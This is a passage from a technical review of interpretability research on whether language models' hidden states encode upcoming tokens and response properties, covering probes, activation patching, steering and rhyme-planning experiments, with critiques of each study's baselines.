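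Linear probes have no such restriction, and their best layer appears to be a different one. Pal and colleagues break down the layer-14 results by the length of the token being read. Averaging these results, weighted by how common each length is, gives the linear map to a hidden state an accuracy of about 25 per cent at that layer, compared with 29.2 per cent at its best one. So the middle layers are where GPT-J's later layers can still use a transplanted state, but not necessarily where the information is most linearly readable.

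### Ordinary text in larger models

In 2026, Ma and Rui ran a test without teacher forcing. They trained linear probes on Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B to predict tokens at several distances in the models' greedy continuations of passages from the Pile. Each probe received one hidden state and none of the tokens between it and the target.

Top-5 accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at $k = 8$ it was indistinguishable from the unigram baseline at every layer of all three models. Top-1 accuracy declined in the same way. The probes' failure at eight tokens is notable because greedy text tends to repeat itself, which should make distant tokens easier to predict.

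The test was a negative control for Ma and Rui's experiments on rhyming couplets, where the probes were much better at predicting a rhyme word about eight tokens ahead. They conclude that hidden states do not generally represent tokens that far ahead.

The probes had very little training data for their size, though. At about 105 tokens per passage, 1,000 training passages give roughly 105,000 examples. Each probe has between 0.8 and 1.4 billion weights, or about 7,000 to 13,000 per example, several times the ratio in *Future Lens*. Such a probe could easily fail to detect a weak signal at $k = 8$. A low-rank probe or a few million more training tokens might extend the limit.

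The token-frequency baseline, however, may overstate how far ahead the probes can read. To beat it at $k = 3$, a probe only has to learn which tokens tend to occur three places after the current token, such as "in", and needs no knowledge of the rest of the sentence. A table of how often each token occurs $k$ places after another would be a stricter baseline, and the probes' accuracy might fall to its level well before $k = 8$.

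### Grammar and path-finding

Would a task that requires looking ahead extend the range? *Internal Planning in Language Models* compares two artificial tasks, using small transformers trained separately on each. The measure is mutual information. Since raw hidden states determine the whole greedy continuation, the researchers compress them first. They train an autoencoder, a network that reduces its input to a short code and then reconstructs it, to represent all the hidden states of a prompt below the last layer by one of 256 codes. A second autoencoder assigns one of 64 codes to the final-layer state from which the model produces a later token. They then count how often each pair of codes occurs together:

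$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

A choice among 256 codes holds at most 8 bits, far too few to store the prompt, so the measure can fall with distance. The researchers divide each value by the largest in the same experiment, so the shapes of the curves are meaningful but their heights are not. The distance $\tau$ is counted from the state that determines a token, so $\tau = 0$ corresponds to $k = 1$.

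The first task uses sequences of 16 to 67 symbols from an artificial grammar. The information that the prompt's code carried about later states fell to about a fifth of its initial value by $\tau = 10$ ($k = 11$). A larger model, with 0.3 billion parameters, showed the same rapid decline. Training a model to predict several tokens at once slowed the decline only slightly.

In the second task, the model reads the edges of a graph in random order and has to write a path from node 1 to node 2. Short paths have two intermediate nodes, as in "1 5 9 2", and long paths have four. The amount of information in the prompt's code about each intermediate node did not steadily decline along the path. It was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first in short paths, and remained comparatively high for all four in long paths.

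The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, but the structure of the short graphs could explain the result more simply. Exactly two nodes connect to the goal, while at least four connect to the start. A model that only looked up the neighbours of each end would narrow the second intermediate node to two candidates and the first to four or more. Looking up the goal's neighbours would also be the first step of a backward search, so the result fits both explanations. The model must do more than this lookup at some point, since the version with ordinary next-token training found a correct short path 92 per cent of the time. It found a correct long path 60 per cent of the time.

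The path tasks show, over a range of only five tokens, that a later token can be as predictable as an earlier one. The answer begins with node 1 at $k = 1$, so the intermediate nodes lie at $k = 2$ and 3 for short paths and at $k = 2$ to 5 for long ones. The codes summarise every position in the prompt, so a single state may hold much less.

The researchers also tried ordinary probing on the larger grammar model. An MLP probe with access to all the prompt's hidden states clearly beat chance only for the immediate next token. They attribute this to the method, because a probe's score depends on how hard the target is as well as on what the states contain. Another possibility is that the information measure detects something other than tokens. For example, a code for the prompt might record how far the sentence has progressed, which would make it informative about later states without identifying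 any upcoming token.

They did not measure how far ahead the prompt's code looks in natural language. On web text they asked instead which earlier hidden states are informative about the next token, and concluded that most of the information in the last 16 positions comes from the very last one. This would be good news for anyone who reads a single state, but the calculation does not support it. Write $E$ for the earlier positions in the block, $F$ for the final one and $D$ for the state that decides the token. What the earlier positions add to the final one is

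$$I(E;D \mid F) = I(E,F;D) - I(F;D)$$

The paper's appendix subtracts $I(E;D)$ instead. The result measures what the final position adds to the earlier ones, so its low value, about 0.3, can't show that the earlier positions add little.

### Lists of numbers

The range may also change while a model is writing. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to guess the heights of random British adults. They generated 69 lists of 60 guesses per model, using greedy decoding and a different starting number for each list. They then used LASSO, a linear regression that sets most of its weights to zero, to predict later numbers from one hidden state.

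As in ordinary text, the predictions became much worse with distance. Yan and colleagues then fixed the distance at eight tokens, the position of the third number after the comma where they read the state, and fitted a separate regression at each comma in the list. The regressions predicted that number poorly early in the list, but as the list grew, the share of variance they explained rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and approached 1.0 for Qwen.

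Their explanation is that a human-written prompt is unfamiliar to the model, which makes its early plans unreliable. As the model's own text fills the context, the context becomes more familiar and the model keeps to its plans for longer. If this is right, other studies found a short range partly because they read states soon after human-written text.

A more mundane explanation is that the lists may repeat themselves. Greedy decoding can easily fall into a loop when generating a list of heights, and once the list starts to cycle, a state that records the last few numbers also predicts the next few. Yan and colleagues chose the task partly because the prompt asks for random guesses, which should make each number depend less on the ones before it. But asking for random guesses does not make greedy output random, so an obvious next step would be to check the lists for repeated stretches.

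The regressions can also easily overfit. Each one at a fixed comma has 69 examples and either 3,584 or 4,096 inputs, and Yan and colleagues describe no held-out lists, so the share of variance explained may measure how well the regression fits its training data. With a fixed LASSO penalty, this fit also improves when the target numbers are more spread out, because the penalty then matters less relative to the errors. If the numbers differ more between the 69 lists as the lists grow, the score would rise without any change in what the hidden states contain.

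The decline with distance is more reliable, because scores fell at long distances even though overfitting should have raised them there. Yan and colleagues pooled all the positions in the lists for this analysis. That left many pairs of state and number to fit at short distances but very few at the longest, which made overfitting more likely there.

A second experiment tested the familiar-context explanation using only the models' outputs. Each model saw 64 numbers from a normal distribution and continued the list, then continued a list made up only of its own numbers. If familiar context helps, the first new number should be closer to the true mean in the second case. For Llama, the first number changed significantly for five of the seven means, moving closer to the true mean in three cases and further away in two. For Qwen, none of the seven changes was significant. The evidence for this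 explanation is weak so far, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested it on free text.

### How far ahead, and in which texts?

In ordinary text, a linear probe on one hidden state predicts the token at $k = 2$ somewhat better than a table of word pairs, at least at positions where the model's next token is correct. Its advantage over plain token frequencies shrinks over the following few tokens and is gone by $k = 8$ with the probes used so far. A model's own layers may extract more from the state than a linear probe can, but the transplant scores do not show how much, because they also depend on information from the tokens in between.

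The short range is partly a result of scoring predictions at an exact position. In the "Marty McFly" example, "Back" is the first decoded token at layer 25, the second at layer 17 and the fourth at layer 13. GPT-J's actual continuation starts with "Back", so a score at $k = 1$ counts layers 13 and 17 as failures, although both readouts contain the start of the right title. An extra "the" or a comma can shift every later word in a sentence, and a state that strongly favours a word without determining its position will look uninformative at each single offset.

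The structured tasks remove this difficulty because each intermediate node in a path has a fixed place in the answer, and the numbers in a list come at regular intervals. In their couplets, Ma and Rui had the probe predict the rhyme word wherever it fell in the second line, so it did not have to predict the line's length. In the paths and the couplets, the prompt also directly restricts the later token, whatever the model writes in between. The node before the goal must connect to the goal, and the last word of a couplet must rhyme. Most words in ordinary prose have no such restriction, and their form and position depend on choices that a linear probe cannot yet read from the state.

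## Predicting properties of the response before it is written

A probe that can't predict the eighth token of an answer may still be able to predict how long the answer will be. Several groups have therefore trained probes to predict one property of the whole response, such as its length, its final answer or whether it is correct, rather than a particular token. Each probe's input is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

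Suppose a user asks whether raw kidney beans are safe to eat. One reply might begin "No, they contain a toxin" and another "Raw kidney beans are poisonous". The two have hardly any tokens in the same positions, so they look quite different to a probe for exact tokens, but both give the same answer. If $g(y)$ is the property of a response $y$, its probability for a prompt $x$ is a sum over all the responses that have it:

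$$p(g(y) = c \mid x) = \sum_{y:\, g(y) = c} p(y \mid x)$$

Each single response may be very improbable while the property is almost certain.

A yes-or-no probe for GPT-J would also be far smaller, with 4,097 weights compared with 206 million for one that covers the full vocabulary. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, found that fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough to train a probe.

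### Six properties of a response

*Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used MLP probes with one hidden layer to predict six properties of responses generated with greedy decoding. It tested four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, and their base versions.

| Property | Source of prompts | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
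| Length in tokens | UltraChat, AlpacaEval | no correlation |
| Number of reasoning steps | GSM8K, MATH | no correlation |
| Animal introduced into a story | TinyStories, ROCStories | 25% |
| Option chosen after an explanation | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA | 20% |
| Whether the chosen option is correct | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge | 50% |
| Whether the model judges a claim correctly | CREAK, FEVER | 50% |

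Dong and colleagues left out stories that name the animal in the first two words and answers that open with the chosen option, because the probe could get these right by predicting only the first tokens. The probes beat chance on all four classification tasks. Predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones in the chat models and more weakly in the base models. The scores are presented in charts without exact figures, and chance is the only baseline.

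Some of the examples were also easier than the set-up suggests. To enlarge the dataset, Dong and colleagues cut responses off several tokens before the revealing word and added the hidden state at the cut. The test set appears to include these examples. In one response, the model writes that Sammy "would go to a populated area" and then chooses option B, "populated areas". Predicting B from a state just before the letter does not show that the prompt's last state contained the choice. However, when Dong and colleagues tested positions along the response separately, accuracy in predicting the animal and correctness was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end, so the early states do seem informative.

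### Is the probe only classifying the question?

The question about Sammy is where he might go if he wants to be where the people are. The options other than B are a race track, the desert, an apartment and a roadblock. Anyone who reads the question can guess that a competent model will choose B, without looking inside the model.

The same problem affects the tests by Ashok and May, who had Llama-3.1-8B write an explanation before giving its answer. On film reviews, the probe predicts whether the model will answer "positive" or "negative". The model is usually right, so a probe that has only learned to recognise positive reviews will usually predict its answer correctly. Similarly, on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, a probe for refusal can learn to recognise the harmful ones.

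Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines whatever a successful probe at this position predicts. The probe may therefore use only features of the question that any good reader could use, and nothing particular to this model. Three controls help to test this possibility.

A text-only classifier learns to predict the same labels from the prompt, without the model's hidden states. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the hidden states carry information about the response beyond what the prompt's text provides. But a probe may beat a weak classifier that only counts words just because the hidden states capture the prompt's meaning better than word counts do.

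Comparing two models on the same prompts tests whether a probe is detecting only difficulty that the models share. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 500, both are wrong on 300, and each alone is right on another 100. A predictor based only on shared difficulty can be right on all 800 questions where the models agree and on half of the other 200, which gives an accuracy of 90 per cent. Its accuracy on those 200 questions is only 50 per cent, so a probe should be tested on them. Shared difficulty is a realistic worry. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found that a model's solutions tended to be longer, and its answers less stable, on mathematics problems that were hard for other models, even among problems it had solved.

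Sampling several answers to the same prompt holds the question constant. If a model is right in seven of ten samples, a probe at the end of the prompt can at best predict the 70 per cent success rate. It can't predict which answers will be right, because the hidden states can differ only after the first sampled token. If a probe on those later states can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same prompt, the question can't explain its success, although the text written so far still might.

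### Whether the answer will be correct

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) compared a probe with a strong text-only classifier on six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. To build the probe, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, averaged the states separately for correctly and incorrectly answered questions, and took the direction from the incorrect average to the correct one. The further a new state lies along this direction, the more likely the model should be to answer correctly.

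The text-only classifier was a logistic regression on a vector that an OpenAI embedding model computes from the question. They trained both on trivia questions and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a random correctly answered question ranks above a random incorrectly answered one (0.5 is chance). They also asked each model to state its confidence. The scores here are averages over the six models.

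| Test questions | Text only | Hidden state | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

On new trivia questions, the text-only classifier outperformed the probe for five of the six models. A probe score of 0.78 is therefore not good evidence by itself that the models anticipate their own success, since the question's text alone predicts that success slightly better.

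The hidden states did better on the other factual questions and on arithmetic. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a signal of the model's own competence that is missing from the text. This is plausible, but the two predictors also differ in form. A difference between two averages is less able than a logistic regression to fit the peculiarities of trivia questions, so it may transfer better for that reason alone. Fitting the same kind of classifier to both vectors would settle this. A test on questions that models answer differently would also be useful, because the highest-scoring correct answers for Mistral 7B included the birth years of Darwin and Einstein, which most models get right.

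When answers are short, another simple explanation is that a correctness probe may be detecting how strongly the model favours its next token. The first token is already part of the answer, and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes the state before it as "one linear projection from the first answer token's logits". The probability of the first token would measure this preference, but the text-only classifier and stated confidence do not.

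Programming tasks avoid this problem, because the first token of a program reveals little about whether it works. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) reports a test of Qwen3-4B on 444 tasks, of which the model solved 40 per cent at the first attempt. A linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted success with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. To remove the effect of length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line between prompt length and each of the 2,560 numbers in the state, then trained the probe on what was left. The AUROC was still 0.842.

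Prompt length is only a rough measure of difficulty, though. The tasks came labelled as easy, medium or hard, so that label is the obvious next baseline. Di Cicco also cut off each response at 1,024 tokens. Any program that needed more would fail however good it was, so the probe may partly predict response length.

By contrast, Ashok and May's probes were near chance at predicting wrong answers to questions with two options. Lucky guesses can't fully explain this. If a model knew 60 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest, a probe that perfectly separated known answers from guesses would still have an AUROC of 0.875. Dong and colleagues did beat chance on two of the same question sets, MedMCQA and ARC, but they used MLP probes, searched over layers and added states from partly written responses.

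### How long the response will be

*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) used both a text-only control and repeated samples. Its linear probe takes as input the last prompt token's hidden states from all layers together, about 135,000 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. The average errors in predicting response length on GSM8K were as follows.

| Prediction | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
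| The median length, for every problem | 58.7 |
| Regression on prompt length and word frequencies | 50.5 |
| Linear probe on the hidden states | 42.3 |
| Median of nine other responses to the same prompt | 34.8 |

The last row estimates how much the length varies by chance when the model answers the same problem again. No probe at the end of the prompt can predict this variation. The probe closes 69 per cent of the gap between the first row and the last. Simple text features account for half of its improvement over the median, and a better text-only classifier might account for more. Harder problems also tend to need longer solutions, so the probe may partly be detecting how hard the problem is.

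Across three models and five natural-language datasets, the probe's error was 57 to 88 per cent of the error from predicting the median. These figures cover only responses that ended within 1,024 tokens, which excluded about a third of Llama's responses on OpenThoughts, a set of long reasoning problems.

Merzouk and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the number of tokens remaining at every position in the response. They compared it with a countdown that starts from the first probe's estimate and subtracts one for each token generated. On GSM8K with Llama, the second probe was off by 36.6 tokens on average and the countdown by 44.0. The second probe beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, so the later states usually contained more information about length. Some of that information could come from the text already written.

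In Qwen3-4B, the probe's estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens across the 55 cases where the model wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction. Since these cases all involve the same token, the probe may simply have learned that "Wait" tends to come well before the end.

Models are much worse at stating a length themselves. When Dong and colleagues asked for an estimate in tokens, the base models' estimates were almost uncorrelated with the real lengths, and most of the chat models did only slightly better. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) attributes failures to follow length instructions to "the absence of an internal representation of length". The probe results are evidence against a literal reading of this claim, but a model needs much more than a rough estimate of a response's usual length to write exactly 300 words.

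### The content of the next paragraph

Researchers can also use a probe to try to predict what a passage will be about, without choosing from a fixed list of answers. *Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) tests this on Llama-3.2-3B at the line break between two paragraphs. One method copies the break's hidden states at all layers into an otherwise blank prompt and has the model continue from there. The other uses a linear map to turn the states into a vector of 1,024 numbers, which a separate model, SONAR, decodes into text.

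They used the cosine similarity of text embeddings to compare the results with the paragraph Llama had actually written. They also had Llama write from a prompt that was blank except for the first few tokens of the real paragraph.

| Method | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Copied hidden states | 0.43 |
| First five tokens revealed | 0.50 |
| Linear map to SONAR | 0.55 |
| Full earlier text, written again | 0.82 |

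GPT-4o-mini judged the linear map's text to be in at least a related field 76 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for the copied states. Both methods recovered moderately specific details less often, the linear map in 3 per cent of cases and the copied states in 15 per cent, compared with 79 per cent when the paragraph was written again from the full text.

The objection about classifying the question applies here too. In an article on Mayan architecture, the next paragraph is probably also about Mayan architecture, so a state that records only the article's subject will score well on topic. Writing the paragraph again is the only baseline in the table that has access to the earlier text. Comparing each paragraph with the one before it would show how much of the score comes from a continuing subject.

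Pochinkov and colleagues tested changes of subject, using Gemma-2-9B and 20 pairs of topics. Text generated from states copied just before the break between topics had a similarity of 0.12 to the second topic, compared with 0.48 for states copied at the break. They take this as moderate evidence that the model forms its plan for a paragraph only when it reaches that paragraph. But a state copied from the middle of a sentence mainly leads the model to finish that sentence, so it could contain the next topic without making the model write about it straight away.

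### Uses and transfer to new prompts

For many practical uses, it doesn't matter whether a probe detects the model's anticipation of its response or only a feature of the question, such as whether a review is positive. Ashok and May use their probes to skip the explanation when the answer is already predictable. The probe answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, which they set so that it agreed with the model on at least 90 per cent of the validation examples it answered. Otherwise the model writes its explanation. Across 27 classification datasets, this saved 65 per cent of the computation on average and reduced accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

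The same method can predict a refusal or a badly formatted answer before the model starts writing. For refusals, the probes gave a confident prediction on 83 per cent of a set of harmful and harmless requests, but on only 15 per cent of one set that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions. Those predictions were correct more than 90 per cent of the time. For low-confidence responses, the probes gave a prediction in only about 4 per cent of cases. Servers can use estimates of response length to group requests whose responses will be similarly long, which makes processing more efficient.

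What the probe has learned matters much more when the prompts change. When Ashok and May tested their probes on multiple-choice and sentiment datasets left out of training, the average loss of accuracy was 2.3 points, while the saving rose to 81 per cent. The two averages cover different mixtures of tasks, but the probes evidently did not become less confident on unfamiliar data. A threshold set on one kind of prompt is therefore little guarantee of accuracy on another.

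Correctness probes transferred from trivia to other factual questions but not to GSM8K, where the score for the 70-billion-parameter model was 0.499, no better than chance. Merzouk and colleagues tested how often a probe trained to predict response length on one dataset did better on another than always guessing that dataset's median length. Probes trained on natural language did better in 29 of 44 tests, and probes trained on counting up or down in 2 of 28. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, Llama's probe from the counting task was off by 229 tokens on average, compared with 172 for guessing the median.

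## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

Dong and colleagues' probes could predict from the end of a prompt which animal a model would introduce into a story. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, repeated the test on Llama-3-8B and the Qwen3 models, then checked whether the hidden states at that position determined the animal. They paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. While the model ran on the first prompt, they replaced the hidden states at its last token in every layer with those from the second prompt.

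If those states held the choice of animal, the model should now introduce the second prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10 per cent of cases and kept the original animal in more than 70 per cent. Yet the probes for Llama-3-8B had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.6 to 0.7, compared with about 0.25 for guessing among the four animals.

A likely reason is that the model could still read the opening of the first story at earlier positions, and chose a fitting animal only when it had to name one. The state at the end of the prompt would then contain facts about the story that make a fox likely, but not a decision to write "fox". Another possible reason, which Hanna and Ameisen point out, is that the model stores the choice at several positions, so changing one of them may not be enough.

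Probes can also succeed where no planning is needed. If a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict several later numbers from the hidden state at "4", but the model can work out each number when it gets there. To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers have to change the hidden state and see what the model then writes.

### Two ways to change a hidden state

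Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run. Ma and Rui use it on rhyming couplets. One of their prompts has a first line ending in "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and a second prompt has "fear" in place of "fright". They run the second prompt and save the hidden state at one position and layer. They then run the first prompt, overwrite the state at the same position and layer with the saved one, and let the model finish the couplet:

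$$h_i^{\ell}(\text{fright}) \leftarrow h_i^{\ell}(\text{fear})$$

In one successful case, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear", a word that was not in its prompt. Ma and Rui count how often this happens over many samples, then repeat the test at every layer. Pal and colleagues perform the same operation in their transplants, but Ma and Rui use it to test what the state does in the task the model was already performing.

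Steering adds a vector to the state and leaves the rest of it in place. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, collected 85 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight" or "-ing". To steer from one family to another, they average the states at the same layer and position over each group and add 1.5 times the difference:

$$h_i^{\ell} \leftarrow h_i^{\ell} + 1.5\,\left(\bar{h}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{h}_{\text{-ing}}\right)$$

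They do this at a single token. Ma and Rui prefer patching because their steering runs needed 1,000 training prompts. But Maar and colleagues found that vectors from a few examples, or even one pair, could often steer the most capable models.

Both methods need controls, because damaging a state can also change the output. Ma and Rui replaced the state with zeros, and separately with a state from a sentence about the weather. With these replacements, the models rhymed with the second prompt's word at most occasionally, while the real patches reached 96 per cent in Gemma-3-27B and 90 per cent in Qwen3-32B on the fright/fear pair. They report these controls for the last word of the first line but not for the line break, where they made their main finding. In their tests of grammatical agreement, Hanna and Ameisen switched off or amplified chosen features, and did the same to randomly selected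 active features as a control.

Even a well-controlled intervention can mislead. If the model holds the same information at two positions, patching only one may change nothing. A patched state may also affect the output through a route the model hardly uses without the patch. Ma and Rui leave this possibility open for their own result. An average difference between two groups of lines includes everything that distinguishes them, so a vector for "-ight" may add ideas of darkness and stars along with the sound. If the added vector is too large, the text breaks down. Hanna and Ameisen found that steering too strongly could make a model write the target word where it made no sense, or write only that word.

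### Reading the rhyme at the line break

In their May 2026 workshop paper, Ma and Rui first trained probes to predict the rhyme word from states at different positions. The two important positions are the last word of the first line, such as "fright", and the line break after it, where the model has read the first line but not started the second. In the largest models of all three families, the line-break probe did much better than probes at positions within the second line. If the model only accumulated clues as it wrote, probes at later positions should have done better, since they are closer to the rhyme.

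The measure was the gap in accuracy between the line break and the first token of the second line, at the layer where the gap was largest. In Gemma-3, the gap grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the confidence intervals for the gap included zero, but the largest model in each family had a clear gap.

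Picking the best layer inflates these figures. With 200 test couplets, a difference between two accuracies will typically be off by 0.04 or 0.05, so picking the best of a few dozen layers could produce much of the 0.11 by chance, but could not plausibly produce the 0.38.

The probe may still be relying on common rhyme pairs. Probes at the first line's last word also performed well, starting in the early layers, where the state mainly records which word it is. A probe could recognise "fright" there and predict "night" because couplets often pair the two, without using any plan the model has made. A probe at the line break could do the same if attention has copied "fright" there, which Ma and Rui mention as an alternative explanation. They have no baseline that predicts the rhyme from the first line's last word alone, which would serve the same purpose as the bigram table at $k = 1$.

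### Which models use the line break?

Ma and Rui ran their patching experiments on five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples per pair. The percentages below show how often the model rhymed with the other prompt's word when Ma and Rui replaced the states at one position in every layer.

| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
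| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B responded to a change at the line break. When one layer was patched at a time, its response rate peaked at 0.63 at layer 33 (95 per cent interval 0.48 to 0.78). A probe could also predict the rhyme from the line-break states of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but the same patch had almost no effect at any layer in those models.

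The results at the last word are easier to misread, because patching "fear" over "fright" in the first few layers amounts to changing the word in the prompt, which would change the rhyme anyway. The pattern across layers is more informative. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word stopped changing the rhyme at around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to change it. Presumably the model has copied the rhyme to the line break by then, so changing the original word no longer has an effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word kept working in later layers, so the model must still be getting the second line's rhyme from that word.

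The interval comes from resampling five pairs, which allow only 126 different resamples, and intervals from so few groups tend to be too narrow. The rates for individual pairs at layer 33 ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. The exact figure of 0.63 is therefore uncertain, though even the weakest pair's rate was far above the other models' average rates.

Steering experiments with far more data support the contrast. When Ma and Rui steered between ten rhyme schemes, steering at the line break in Gemma-3-27B produced the target rhyme 85 to 95 per cent of the time at layers 30 to 40, but again had no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering at the last word worked in all of them, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B.

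### Five attention heads

Each attention layer has several heads, and each head attends to earlier positions independently. Ma and Rui looked for the heads that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Replacing the output of one head at a time had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attended from the line break to the line's last word. The top three gave that word at least 95 per cent of their attention.

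Patching the top three heads together still did almost nothing. Patching the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, made the model switch to the other rhyme in 46 per cent of samples. Someone who patched heads only one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

A stricter version, two-stage path patching, isolates the route from the last word through these heads. Ma and Rui first ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's state replaced by the one for "fear", and saved each head's output at the line break. They then ran the unchanged "fright" prompt and inserted the saved outputs of the chosen heads. Using five heads gave a rate of 57 per cent, compared with 63 per cent from replacing the whole state, so the five heads recovered 90 per cent of that rate. Random sets of heads had no effect, nor did changes to the feed-forward parts.

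The rate fell to 47 per cent with ten heads and 32 per cent with fifteen. Ma and Rui take the peak at five as a sign of a small dedicated mechanism. But the rates varied only from 44 to 57 per cent between five and nine heads, so the data can't establish that five is the right number. The interval for the 90 per cent figure also extends past 100.

They call the change around layer 30 a "handoff" from the last word to the line break. Maar and colleagues' work on the same model suggests that the last word still plays a role. They prevented Gemma-3-27B from attending to the last word, to the line break, or to both. Rhyming collapsed only when they blocked both. So although replacing the state at the line break can change the rhyme, the model can rhyme well without attending to it.

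In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry information about the rhyme from the end of the first line into the second. These heads attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line, but affect the output mainly near the second line's end. On four couplets, setting these two heads' outputs to their values under steering reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect on the competing tokens' scores.

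### A definition with two conditions

A stored rhyme is not yet a plan in the usual sense. A person who plans to end a line on "night" also arranges the words before it so that "night" fits. Hanna and Ameisen build this into their definition of latent planning, which requires an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. It causes the model to write that word at least two tokens later ($k \geq 2$). They call this forward planning.
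2. It causes the model to write a context in which the word fits. They call this backward planning.

Their example of a representation that affects a later word but not the words before it is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the representation of "Austin" need not have affected that choice.

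English articles make a convenient test of the second condition. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because "accountant" follows. The dataset had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 called for "an". Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters wrote "a" every time. Of the five model sizes analysed, only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right.

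Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, networks that imitate a model's feed-forward layers using features, few of which are active on any one input. At the word "is", Qwen3-14B had active features for "accountant" and accounting, which activated other features that promote "an".

They then changed the features. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases it had got wrong, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting random features brought no improvement. Cases where "a" was correct hardly changed with either change to the features, presumably because the model writes "a" by default.

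An "accountant" feature could also raise the score of "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. To test this, the researchers changed the same features but held all the others fixed, so that no later feature could change in response. Most of the effect disappeared, so the influence runs mostly through the features that promote "an". This is what we would expect if the model uses the coming noun to choose the article.

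Hanna and Ameisen's second task addresses the possibility that the model treats "an accountant" as a stock phrase, like one long word. The model completes "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" and has to choose between "is" and "are" before giving the number. The interventions worked here too, although "is 1 dog left" is unlikely to be a stock phrase. The smallest models failed to choose the right verb. When given the wrong one, they still produced the right number, as in "there are 1 dog", so they could work out the number but did not use it in time to choose the verb.

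The choice of article shows planning over a very short distance, since the noun is only two tokens ahead. A Spanish version of the test, with "el" and "la", largely failed because the models had few features for the upcoming noun.

Maar and colleagues report a similar effect in all 23 of their models. They asked questions with answers such as "an elephant" or "a whale" and steered at or near the end of the question. Steering towards "whale" made "a" more common and "an" less common. This doesn't show whether steering changed the noun or the article first, because a model pushed into writing "a" is unlikely to continue with "elephant". They tested the order in a small experiment on "is" and "are" with Gemma-3-27B. For a question with the answer 3, steering towards 1 produced "is" in 93 per cent of samples and "1" in 58 per cent. When they supplied "is" in the prompt instead of steering, the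 model never wrote "1". On that question, at least, the vector must have affected the number as well as the verb, although steering changed the number only occasionally across all the questions.

### Does the line lead up to its rhyme?

A plan for a couplet's rhyme would have to last much longer. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses candidate rhyme words before it starts the second line. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found active features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too.

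The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the next line ended with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This is good evidence for both conditions in the examples shown. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, and other groups can't repeat the work because the model is closed.

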